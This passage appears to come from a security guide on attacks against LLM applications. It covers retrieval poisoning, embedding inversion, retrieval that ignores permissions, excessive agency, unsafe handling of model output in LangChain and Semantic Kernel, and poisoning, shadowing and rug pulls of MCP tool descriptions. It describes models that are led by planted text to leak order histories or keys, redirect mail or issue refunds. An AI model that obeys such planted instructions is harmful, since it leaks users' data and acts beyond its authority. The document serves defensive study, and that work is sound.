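The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that their lengths don't affect the result. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zou and colleagues mostly used the top line alone, which gives the same ranking if every vector has length 1.

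Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. An employee asks which descaler is safe for the steel kettle, and the question's embedding is (3, 4). A planted email has the embedding (4, 3), so its similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The shop's own article on descaling has the embedding (12, 5) and scores (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.86. With *k* = 5, the full ranking might look like this:

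| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted email A | 0.96 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted email B | 0.94 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted email C | 0.91 | Yes |
| 4 | The shop's article on descaling | 0.86 | Yes |
| 5 | Planted email D | 0.84 | Yes |
| 6 | Planted email E | 0.81 | No |
| 7 | A closed case about a leaking kettle | 0.52 | No |

The model reads four passages that recommend the firm's brand and one that doesn't.

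In the basic version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker can't see the store, the retriever or the model. Each planted text repeats the target question to make the text similar to it, then states the false answer in a short passage. Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine texts. With Google's PaLM 2, the application gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions in the three collections. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

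Tests on the smallest collection show why both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only the question, the search always found it, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they planted only the false passage, the search found about half of the copies and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On another collection, the false passage alone worked every time, so repeating the question helps only when the passage wouldn't rank highly by itself.

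These success rates are partly due to planting five texts and retrieving five passages (*k* = 5). On the smallest collection, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted, which left almost no other text for the model to use. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles sources that disagree.

### Rerankers, newer attacks and defences

Many applications now add a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together, whereas the first search only compares their separately calculated embeddings. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the first search fetch 100 passages and a reranker keep five. They trained the reranker only on harmless text and added the question to every candidate so that planted texts gained nothing by repeating it. The table gives attack success rates for one dataset and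 one model, Llama 3 8B.

| Planted text | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, basic version | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, which calls the true answer outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Yang and colleagues' own attack | 82.2% | 72.2% |

CorruptRAG comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which limits the attacker to one planted text per question. The figure for instructions fell to 2.4% because the reranker almost never passed one on to the model, since an instruction reads less like an answer than a false statement does. The drop doesn't show that the model learned to refuse instructions.

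Yang and colleagues' attack uses text in the confident style of an encyclopedia, then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. Making those edits requires a copy of a reranker, though not necessarily the target's. Without the edits, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time. A single planted document was enough for 58.6% of questions on one dataset and 31.6% on another, so the original study's high rates did not depend entirely on planted documents crowding out accurate ones.

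Dedicated defences helped less against the new attack than the reranker had against older ones. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and combines the answers, lowered the new attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%, probably because combining answers can't recover the truth when most passages are false. TrustRAG, which tries to filter out suspicious passages, lowered the rate to 48.0%. The average response time rose from 2 seconds to 15 with RobustRAG and 10 with TrustRAG, which would be hard to accept in a support tool.

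A defence can also lower the attack success rate while introducing new mistakes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. They also separate answers that endorse a false claim from answers that only mention it. A test that searches for "Brand X" would count "Brand X is not safe" as a successful attack.

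Larger models did not clearly resist better in the original study. On the smallest collection, GPT-4 gave the attacker's chosen answer as often as the much smaller LLaMA-2-7B. Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in their main comparison, so their rates may not apply to the strongest current models. A better model may well reject a false claim about a famous person, but it has less information for checking a claim about the shop's own kettle, because the document store may be its only source.

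### Recovering text from its embedding

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, so a company might keep embeddings with less care than the documents they came from. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) presents a method called vec2text for recovering the original words. The attacker has an embedding and can use the embedding model that produced it. The attack then works by repeated correction:

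1. A trained model makes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model.
3. A second trained model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings match or stop getting closer.

An attacker knows a guessed text is right when its embedding has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target embedding. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word.

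Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same attack against newer commercial embedding models. They used texts of 60–80 characters and allowed up to five corrections. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The figures for Mistral's model were 31.6% and 18.5%.

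The drop from 92% is weak evidence that newer embeddings are safer, because the two studies used different texts and settings. Health questions may have been easier to reconstruct because so many begin with the same phrases. Exact recovery is also a strict standard for privacy, since a reconstruction with one wrong word can still reveal a customer's illness. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often reconstructions preserved names or numbers.

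An obscure embedding model offers limited protection. Vec2text must be trained separately for each embedding model, on 5 million pairs of texts and embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids this by using a single correction model for all embedding models, and advises against storing embeddings in a database that the owner doesn't fully trust. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) examines adding random noise to embeddings as a defence. Noise makes inversion harder, but enough noise would also disrupt the search.

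An attacker who steals embeddings often doesn't need to invert them. A retrieval application needs the original text for the prompt, and if that text is stored with the embeddings, the attacker can read it directly. Inversion matters when a company keeps its documents on its own systems but stores the embeddings with an outside host, or when it deletes a document but not its embedding. A report on stolen embeddings should record the exposed key or open database as the flaw, and consider inversion when judging what the attacker could read.

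### Search that ignores who is asking

*Relevance Is Not Permission* (Kumar, 2026) describes an employee who asks a company's assistant when bonuses are due. The search returns the most relevant passages, including one from a pay review meant only for the personnel department. Every component works as designed, so no alert fires. An embedding represents what a passage means and contains no information about who may read it.

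Even without a model, an ordinary search page connected to the same store would have displayed the same pay review. This comparison is a quick way to recognise an access failure. Telling the model to keep salaries secret wouldn't fix the flaw, because the application has already put the document in the prompt.

It is better to restrict the search to permitted passages from the start than to remove restricted ones afterwards, and Kumar recommends enforcing this inside the database. Suppose the search picks the five nearest passages and then removes those the employee may not see. If four of the five belong to another department, the assistant has one passage left, even though the store holds plenty of permitted ones further down the ranking. Kumar warns of searches that silently return 1 row instead of 10 for this kind of reason. The number of missing results can also leak information. An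 employee who searches for "redundancies in March" and gets one result instead of five can guess that four restricted passages discuss the subject.

The same failure can happen outside the document store. A semantic cache saves answers and reuses them when someone asks a similar question. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59417* (2026) reports that one such cache in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, shared saved answers between users, and rates the flaw critical. If the shop used this cache, a customer asking about a late parcel could receive an answer written for another customer, including that customer's address. OffSeq lists cache poisoning as well as disclosure, because an attacker could also ask a question designed to leave a false answer in the cache.

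A retrieval platform can leak documents through functions other than search. One of the Dify flaws let any user of its console preview any document. The preview function lacked an access check, so repairing the search would not have fixed the flaw.

### False facts, planted instructions and training data

The descaler emails contain a false claim about a product but no instructions, so they are poisoning and not prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands would not flag them. The toaster complaint told the assistant to send order histories to an outside address, so it is both poisoning and prompt injection.

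False rules are harder to classify. "Damaged goods get a double refund" is phrased as a fact, but it counts as an instruction because it governs the assistant's actions. One test is whether the sentence describes something outside the assistant, such as a kettle, or sets what the assistant should do.

Poisoning a document store also differs from poisoning training data. A planted document can take effect at the next search, and its influence on new searches ends when the shop deletes every copy. Deleting a planted web page doesn't change a model that a provider has already trained on it, so the shop depends on the provider to retrain or replace the model.

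Deleting every copy may take some work. If an employee passes on the false advice about descaler and closes the case, the reply enters the store as a new document that no attacker wrote. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a way to trace poisoned text to specific characters in a retrieved passage, which could help find the source. A simpler first check is to turn off any cache and compare the answers with and without the suspicious passages, as in the test for prompt injection. If the false answer disappears without them, it probably came from the store. If it persists, the investigator should look at the rest of the prompt and then at the model.

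### OWASP's entry for vectors and embeddings

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers all three kinds of flaw. It also covers conflicts between sources and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour, such as a chatbot that becomes less sympathetic to a student in debt once it starts retrieving documents. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition lists it as LLM09 with the same scope.

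Only one of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled fell under this entry, but that count is a poor measure of how often retrieval fails. Only eight of the 100 concerned supporting software, the group that includes vector databases. Advisories also leave out flaws in a company's private system, such as a search that doesn't check permissions, and embedding inversion may not involve a bug. Some retrieval flaws were classified under data and model poisoning, where most of the seven advisories affected retrieval components.

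The entry also prompts checks that a team could otherwise miss. A team that has tested its assistant against prompt injection may never have checked whether two customers share an index. SC Media notes that in systems with several customers, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents even when the login controls work. OWASP probably keeps the entry despite the low count because it prompts such checks and because OWASP gives heavy weight to practitioners' votes.

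LLM09:2026 covers so much that it is less useful as a label. OWASP's first example is a CV with hidden text instructing a recruitment system to recommend the candidate, which is also prompt injection. By the same reasoning, the toaster complaint could be labelled LLM09:2026, although other labels describe it better. A report that uses LLM09 should also state whether someone planted a document, obtained embeddings or received a passage they had no right to see.

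## Tool use: too much authority and output that is trusted too far

The toaster complaint was harmless while it sat in the document store. It caused a leak only when the assistant called two tools, one to look up orders and one to send email. The model only proposes a call, such as a $38 refund on a particular order. The application then does three things:

1. It checks the proposal. It might test whether the tool exists, whether the amount is below the limit, and whether an employee has to approve it.
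2. It runs the function, using its own login to the payment system.
3. It returns the result to the context window.

People often confuse two flaws that take effect at step 2. In *excessive agency*, the call is well formed, passes the checks and does what the tool offers, but the application should not have been able to make it. An unjustified $200 refund is an example. In *improper output handling*, the application trusts the model's text and passes it to another program, such as a database or browser, which then does something the developers never offered. For example, a calculator tool might delete files when given a crafted expression.

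### Borrowed authority

Excessive agency often makes the application a confused deputy, which means it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, a customer who can't log in to a shop's payment system might email the shop's assistant, which can, and ask for a payment. If the assistant complies, the payment system receives a valid login and a permitted amount, with no sign that the request began with her. This is a different flaw from a stolen password, because the assistant used its own login.

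OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that each action run with the permissions of the user it serves, and that the receiving system check every request. The toaster attack would still have worked under the employee's own login, because the employee may open any customer's orders. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a narrower limit, restricting authority to the task. For the shop, that means access only to the orders in the open case.

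OWASP also counts damage caused by a model's own mistake, even without an attacker, so a misread receipt can expose the same excessive authority as a malicious email.

### Functions, permissions and independence

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, and one tool can have all of them.

The assistant has too many functions if it can do things its job doesn't require. Suppose the orders server also lets callers change a delivery address, because the warehouse uses that function. A planted email could get the assistant to redirect a $900 oven to a stranger, and the refund limit wouldn't prevent this because no refund is involved. The shop should remove the function from the assistant's tools. OWASP also warns about tools that a team tried during development and forgot to remove, and about open-ended tools, such as one that runs any system command when the application only needs to write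 a file.

Permissions are a separate problem because even a function the assistant needs can have access to too much. The assistant has to look up orders, but its login gives it access to every customer's orders, and its refund function accepts any order number. In OWASP's example, a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records.

The third cause is too much independence, which OWASP calls autonomy. OpenAI suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. For refunds, this is a sum of money. Suppose a planted email makes the assistant repeat a refund, and the accounts team notices after 300 refunds in one day. For the table, suppose also that employees refuse every bad refund they are asked to approve.

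| Limit per refund | Employee approval | Daily cap on unapproved refunds | Worst loss that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | None | None | 300 × $200 = $60,000 |
| $50 | None | None | 300 × $50 = $15,000 |
| $200 | For refunds over $50 | None | 300 × $50 = $15,000 |
| $200 | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $200 | For refunds over $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The approval rule in the third row saves no more than a lower limit would, because an attacker can keep every refund at $50. The daily cap makes the biggest difference. Adding approval to it doesn't change the worst loss, but the attacker then needs 20 refunds instead of 5 to reach $1,000, which gives the accounts team more chance to notice. However, an attacker who uses up the cap by nine in the morning forces employees to handle every other refund by hand that day.

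A refund can meet all of these limits and still be unjustified. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and renews a subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Similarly, a $40 refund on an order that nobody complained about would meet every limit in the table. If the refund function accepted only the order in the open case and never refunded more than the order's price, the loss from a hijacked case about a $40 kettle would be at most $40.

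Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objects to this whole approach. He told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. That is a drawback for an agent that maintains software, but the shop's assistant doesn't repair anything, so the shop would lose little by restricting it.

### Output that another program interprets

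OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends to other programs. The right check depends on the program that receives the text.

| Destination | What can go wrong | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, which runs typed commands | Text becomes an extra command | Call one fixed program and pass the text as data |
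| Database | Text becomes part of a query | Use parameterised queries |
| Browser | Text runs as a script | Encode it so that the browser only displays it |
| File system | A file name leads outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and check it |
| Terminal | Hidden characters control the display | Remove them or make them visible |

An early example is a component of LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, that answered arithmetic questions by evaluating a calculation written by the model. Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374* explains that the component did this with Python's exec function, which runs any text as code. A user could therefore ask a question that led the model to write a different program, and LangChain would run it. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) describes the flaw as one that "allows prompt injection attacks", which identifies the attacker's way in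 rather than the mistake of running the model's text as code.

Developers were still making this mistake three years later. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, includes a small document store that keeps its data in memory. In CVE-2026-26030, the path from prompt to sink was as follows:

1. An attacker's text reached the model, for example in a retrieved document.
2. The model chose the search tool and filled in its parameters.
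3. The framework used those values in a filter that narrows the search.
4. The filter passed them to eval, another Python function that runs text as code.
5. The code ran on the computer hosting the agent.

Microsoft's *When Prompts Become Shells* (2026) reports that a single prompt opened the calculator program on that computer, a harmless demonstration that an attacker could have run something else. The CVE Program's record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), rates the flaw 10 out of 10 and lists version 1.39.4 as the fix. The model filled in search parameters, as designed. Cantina, a security company, blames the framework and tools for trusting those parameters.

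Checking code for dangerous operations before running it is a weak defence, because whoever writes the check has to anticipate every dangerous combination the language allows. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* cites a technical post titled "AST-filtered eval is not a sandbox". An AST, or abstract syntax tree, represents the structure of a piece of code, and a check can search it for forbidden operations. A search filter needs only a field, a comparison and a value, such as "price below 50", so the application can accept these as data and never run the model's text.

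### Terminals and automatic links

In 2026, OWASP added terminals and automatic links to its output-handling entry. Developers may not think of these as running anything. According to Invicti, the entry also covers code editors that interpret the same control sequences as terminals.

A terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, treats some sequences of characters as instructions to change a colour, move the cursor or erase a line instead of displaying them. If a coding assistant prints the model's text unchanged, a sequence planted in a file could erase a warning or hide the command the programmer is about to approve. The shop's engineers run a similar risk when they read the assistant's logs in a terminal, because the model's summaries may repeat sequences from customers' emails. If the logs contain an email's original text, the flaw is an ordinary software vulnerability,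 because the model plays no part in it.

An app that loads images automatically can leak data in an image's web address, as the ChatGPT app for macOS did. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a case from May 2026 involving Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and the email could contain images from external servers. Opening it could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files, even though only the user received the email.

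A list of approved image sources helps only while someone maintains it. Salesforce's agent page had such a list, but one of the approved domains had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received details of sales leads through an image URL.

### Escaping or less authority

An investigator can tell the two flaws apart by asking whether correctly escaping or validating the output would have stopped the attack, or whether only reducing authority would have. Escaping means marking text so that the receiving program treats it as plain data, and validation means checking that it has the expected form. Either would have stopped the LangChain attack, since a calculation never needs to be a general program, but they wouldn't stop an unjustified refund, because "$200" is a valid amount.

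"Validation" can also mean checking whether an action is allowed, which makes it harder to distinguish from limiting authority. The mail tool validates form if it checks that the recipient is a properly written email address. Checking that the address belongs to the customer in the open case limits the tool's authority, even if both checks are in the same function.

Misclassifying the flaw leads to a fix that doesn't work. If the shop treats the toaster leak as an output-handling flaw, it might make the mail tool reject badly written addresses and strip scripts from messages. Neither check would stop the next leak, because the supposed auditor's address is valid and an order history contains no script. If the shop blocked that address, the attacker would use another.

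Developers can just as easily make the opposite mistake: when a case summary runs a script in an employee's browser, they might blame excessive agency and remove the assistant's refund and mail tools. The script would still run, because it uses the employee's login, which the assistant's permissions don't affect. To prevent this, the page has to encode the summary before displaying it.

Some flaws need both fixes. One is CVE-2026-25592, which Microsoft disclosed together with the search flaw. According to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*, it let the model call a function for downloading files to the host computer. The security blog infosecge explains that a planted instruction could save a script in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run when the user signs in. The repair stopped the model from calling the function and added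 file path checks for other code that calls it. Path checks alone would have blocked the startup folder but left the model with a function that its developers had no reason to give it.

One of OWASP's examples of improper output handling is also debatable. A user asks a database chat feature to delete all the tables, the model writes the query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries can't help because the model writes the whole query, and the query does exactly what it was written to do. A check that allows only read queries would work if it had no gaps, but a read-only database account is more dependable. The flaw fits both labels, improper output handling and too much authority, and restricting the account is the first repair to make.

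The question also helps in choosing CWE numbers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches excessive agency with CWE-862 (missing authorisation), output handling with CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping), and prompt injection with CWE-94 (code injection). The CVE Program uses CWE-94 for the flaw in the Semantic Kernel filter, which should be fixed in the code that handles the output.

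### The lethal trifecta

Developers can look for dangerous combinations of tools before anyone finds an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An agent with all three can follow instructions hidden in the content and send the private data to an attacker. The shop's assistant has all three, since it reads order histories and strangers' emails and can send mail. Willison recommends removing one of the three, usually the ability to send data out, because an agent without private data or outside content is much less useful.

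It is hard to block every route for stealing data through an agent. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could by default contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own API. An attacker could supply their own API key and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. Even if the shop removed the mail tool and blocked every outside link, a planted email could still trigger refunds.

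A more recent objection is that models may now resist these attacks well enough to make the rule too strict. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow actions without asking the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison welcomes the result but wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation instructions look routine. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If 4% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05). The result supports giving a coding agent more freedom, but it is weak evidence about a shop's assistant with different tools.

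### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it can change things or communicate externally (C).

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The shop's assistant needs all three to do its job. Meta's email example limits C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Restricting recipients is not enough in a support system, because the customer may be the attacker. She can ask the assistant to send other people's orders to the address on her own account, so the shop would also have to restrict which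 orders the assistant can open.

Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an employee approving an occasional refund may pay more attention than a developer approving a stream of commands. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination as well as the tool's name. Still, the shop shouldn't rely on the refund table's assumption that employees will refuse every bad request.

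An assistant with B and C but no untrusted input can still misunderstand an employee and refund the wrong order. Meta's diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, therefore goes too far in labelling every pair of properties "Safe". Meta's text does list agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

The rule also counts properties per session, and Meta defines a session as starting with a fresh context window. The shop's assistant can start a new session with only an employee's request in its prompt, then load a note it wrote last week after reading a malicious email. Unless the application records where its notes came from, the session will appear to have only properties B and C when it has all three.

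## Model Context Protocol servers

The shop can limit what its own tools do because it wrote them, but the parcel-tracking tool belongs to the delivery firm, which writes its code and description and can change either without asking the shop. The assistant reaches this tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic donated the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits.

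### What passes between an application and a server

MCP has three roles. The *host* is the AI application, in this case the shop's assistant. Inside the host, a *client* manages the connection to one server, so the assistant has two clients. A *server* is a program that offers tools. They interact as follows:

1. Someone adds a server to the host. For a remote server like the delivery firm's, this means entering a web address and usually logging in. For a local server, it means giving the host a command that starts the program on the same machine.
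2. The client asks for the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, its description and a schema, which defines the arguments.
3. The host puts this text in the context window, next to the tools from every other server.
4. When the model requests a call, the client sends it to the server, which runs the function and returns the result.

The model and the user don't see the same text.

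| Text | Who writes it | Does the model read it? | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Server's operator | Yes | Usually |
| Title | Server's operator | Usually not | Yes, since it exists for display |
| Description | Server's operator | Yes | Often only a simplified version |
| Notes on each argument | Server's operator | Yes | Rarely |
| Arguments of a call | Model | Yes | Depends on the host |
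| Result | Server | Yes | Depends on the host |

The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends, but doesn't require, that hosts show users the arguments before each call and let a person refuse it. It requires clients to distrust a tool's *annotations* (optional labels for its behaviour) unless they trust the server. It has no similar rule for tool descriptions, which influence the model more.

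### Poisoned descriptions

*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, shows how a malicious server can use a tool's description to steal data. In one experiment with Cursor, a coding assistant, a server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login keys and put them in an extra argument. The model did so, and the keys went to the server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window hid the part of the arguments that contained the keys. Invariant Labs named this attack *tool poisoning*.

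For the second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email server. They changed the adding tool's description to claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor sent every message there, even when the user specified a different recipient. This is *tool shadowing*, in which one server's text changes how the model uses another server's tool. The attack works even if the model never calls the malicious tool. The delivery firm's server could redirect the shop's outgoing mail in the same way, even when nobody had asked about a parcel. Restricting the mail tool to the customer's own address would prevent this.

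Reading a tool's description before approving it gives only temporary protection, because the server can send a different one later. Invariant Labs calls this change a *rug pull*. Christian Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change a description at any time, while a local server's description changes only when the user installs an update. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved description and checks the current description against it before using the tool. Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start.

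Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow poisoned descriptions in *When the Manual Lies*. They wrote 32 test cases, covering harms such as leaking private data and deleting files, and ran each one five times on eight models. Each run took place in an isolated test environment and began with a harmless request, such as summarising a document. An attack counted as a success only if it left evidence in that environment, such as a new file or a record of data being sent out. Average success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also finished the user's task more than 91% of the time on average, so most users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

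Attacks succeeded 83% of the time when the attacker introduced a new tool and 95% when the attacker altered an existing one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' trust in familiar tools. But they also disguised the instructions differently, as a requirement in new tools and as routine maintenance in existing ones, so the wording may explain the difference. A safety filter reduced GPT-4o's rate to 84.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 98.0% to 99.8% with the filter, but a difference of about three runs in 160 is too small to show that the filter did harm. Some DeepSeek and Claude models detected the damage afterwards and tried to undo it, which can restore a deleted file but can't retrieve data that has already been sent out.

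These rates probably overstate the risk with a current model, because all eight models are old by late 2026 and newer ones have done much better against other kinds of injection. The benchmark also didn't place the same instructions in emails or search results, so it can't show whether they are more dangerous in a tool description.

### Attacks that bypass the model

A malicious server can also attack the software that connects to it. CVE-2025-6514 affects mcp-remote, a package that MCP clients use to reach remote servers. During login, the server supplies the address of a login page. According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a crafted address could make the user's computer run the attacker's commands, and the flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developers' systems. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes such flaws as arising when the client opens the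 address through a shell, which interprets part of it as another command. The maintainers now require clients to reject dangerous kinds of address and never to open any address through a shell.

In both this case and the Cursor experiments, the user connects to a malicious server, but the two vulnerabilities need different fixes. The model never reads the login address, so a model that refused every planted instruction would not have protected mcp-remote, and handling addresses correctly would not have stopped the adding tool from stealing keys.

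The command that starts a local server is another weak point. The official kits read it from a configuration and run it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many products let outsiders influence that configuration and so choose the command. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. In LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), a logged-in user could supply the command directly, without needing the model. A flaw with the same cause in the code editor Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) let an attacker use prompt injection against the model to run a command without a click from the user.

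OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kits, but Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and leaving developers to check their own input. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy also lists some attacks over this local connection, known as stdio, as intended behaviour rather than vulnerabilities.

Anthropic is right that the function exists to start programs. A product that lets an untrusted user set the command has an ordinary injection flaw and needs a fix even if the kit changes. A safer default could still have prevented the same mistake in many products at once. OX Security is too optimistic when it claims that changing the kits would have protected millions of users instantly. It suggests a list of approved commands, but its own table of flaws includes one in which an attacker bypassed such a list through the arguments of an approved program. Its estimate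 of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper limit, because an installation is at risk only if someone untrusted can reach the configuration.

The maintainers require hosts that add local servers with one click to show the full command and ask for approval. This helps when an attacker sends an employee a malicious setup link, but not when the attacker fills in the form themselves.

### Kits that don't enforce the rules

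*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) examines whether the ten official kits implement the protocol's rules. The researchers counted 275 rules in a 2025 version of the specification, of which only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements. The rest were recommendations, options, or requirements that apply only in certain cases. They used program analysis and a language model to look for each rule in each kit, and reported the rule missing in 1,270 of the 2,750 checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the reported omissions and found that about 14% were wrong.

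The analysis marked 1,265 of the omissions as potential security risks, but it counted any omission that gave an attacker control over a message's content or timing, and almost any missing rule about messages would do that. The reports that the researchers sent to maintainers are better evidence. They sent 26, and the maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority. One of those five described an ordinary authentication flaw in the Python kit's client. The client checked that a login token existed and hadn't expired, but not who had issued it, so it could send a token meant for one server to another. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list, the July 2026 specification added a related rule that clients must store credentials by issuer and never reuse them with a different one.

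The kits did not implement 275 of 590 unconditional requirements (47%) and 995 of 2,160 other rules (46%). These similar rates don't support Yang and colleagues' explanation that the gaps come from the number of optional rules. Turning recommendations into requirements may therefore achieve little unless someone tests the kits. The maintainers were already planning such tests and invited the researchers to contribute.

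The paper's main example is a notice that a server should send when its tools change. The Python kit had a function for sending it, but changing a tool didn't trigger that function. The maintainers agreed that sending the notice was good practice, but the July 2026 specification still only recommends it. Requiring the notice would help servers run honestly keep their clients up to date, but it wouldn't stop a rug pull, because an attacker who runs the server can leave the notice out. Pinning works better because the client checks for changes itself.

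### The OWASP MCP Top 10

OWASP's MCP list was still in beta in late 2026. Its entries fall into three groups: flaws in the protocol's design, ordinary software flaws, and management failures. The last column of the table shows whether developers can best address each risk in the server itself, in a gateway (shared infrastructure that monitors several servers) or in the protocol, according to *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026).

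| Entry | What goes wrong | Group | Main place for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP01 Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure | Credentials leak through code, logs or stored context | Ordinary | Server |
| MCP02 Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep | Permissions grow beyond what the task needs | Ordinary or management | Server |
| MCP03 Tool Poisoning | Someone tampers with a tool, its description or its output to mislead the model | Design | Protocol |
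| MCP04 Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering | A component the server relies on is malicious | Ordinary | Server |
| MCP05 Command Injection & Execution | Untrusted input becomes a command | Ordinary | Server |
| MCP06 Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads | The model obeys instructions in content it reads | Design, in part | Protocol |
| MCP07 Insufficient Authentication & Authorization | The server doesn't check who is calling or what they may do | Ordinary | Server |
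| MCP08 Lack of Audit and Telemetry | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Management | Gateway |
| MCP09 Shadow MCP Servers | Staff run servers that nobody has approved | Management | Gateway |
| MCP10 Context Injection & Over-Sharing | One task's or user's data reaches another | Design, in part | Protocol |

Rug pulls and tool shadowing have no entries of their own and fit best under MCP03. Tool shadowing is easy to confuse with MCP09 because of the name, but MCP09 covers shadow servers, which are unapproved and may never send the model misleading text. An example is a copy of the orders server that an engineer set up for an experiment and left running with its default password.

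MCP06 and MCP10 belong only partly to the design group because they also happen without MCP. For example, the toaster complaint reached the shop's model through email and the document store. MCP03 and MCP06 overlap because OWASP's definition of tool poisoning includes a tool's output, so an instruction hidden in a parcel's status could get either label. MCP06 is the clearer label when the instruction is in the content a tool returns, and MCP03 is clearer when someone has altered the tool or its description. Krakauer and Schaad call MCP06 "Intent Flow Subversion", so a report should give the entry's title as well as its number.

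MCP04 covers packages that are malicious when a user installs them, such as postmark-mcp. These packages belong under supply chain. MCP02 is close to excessive agency.

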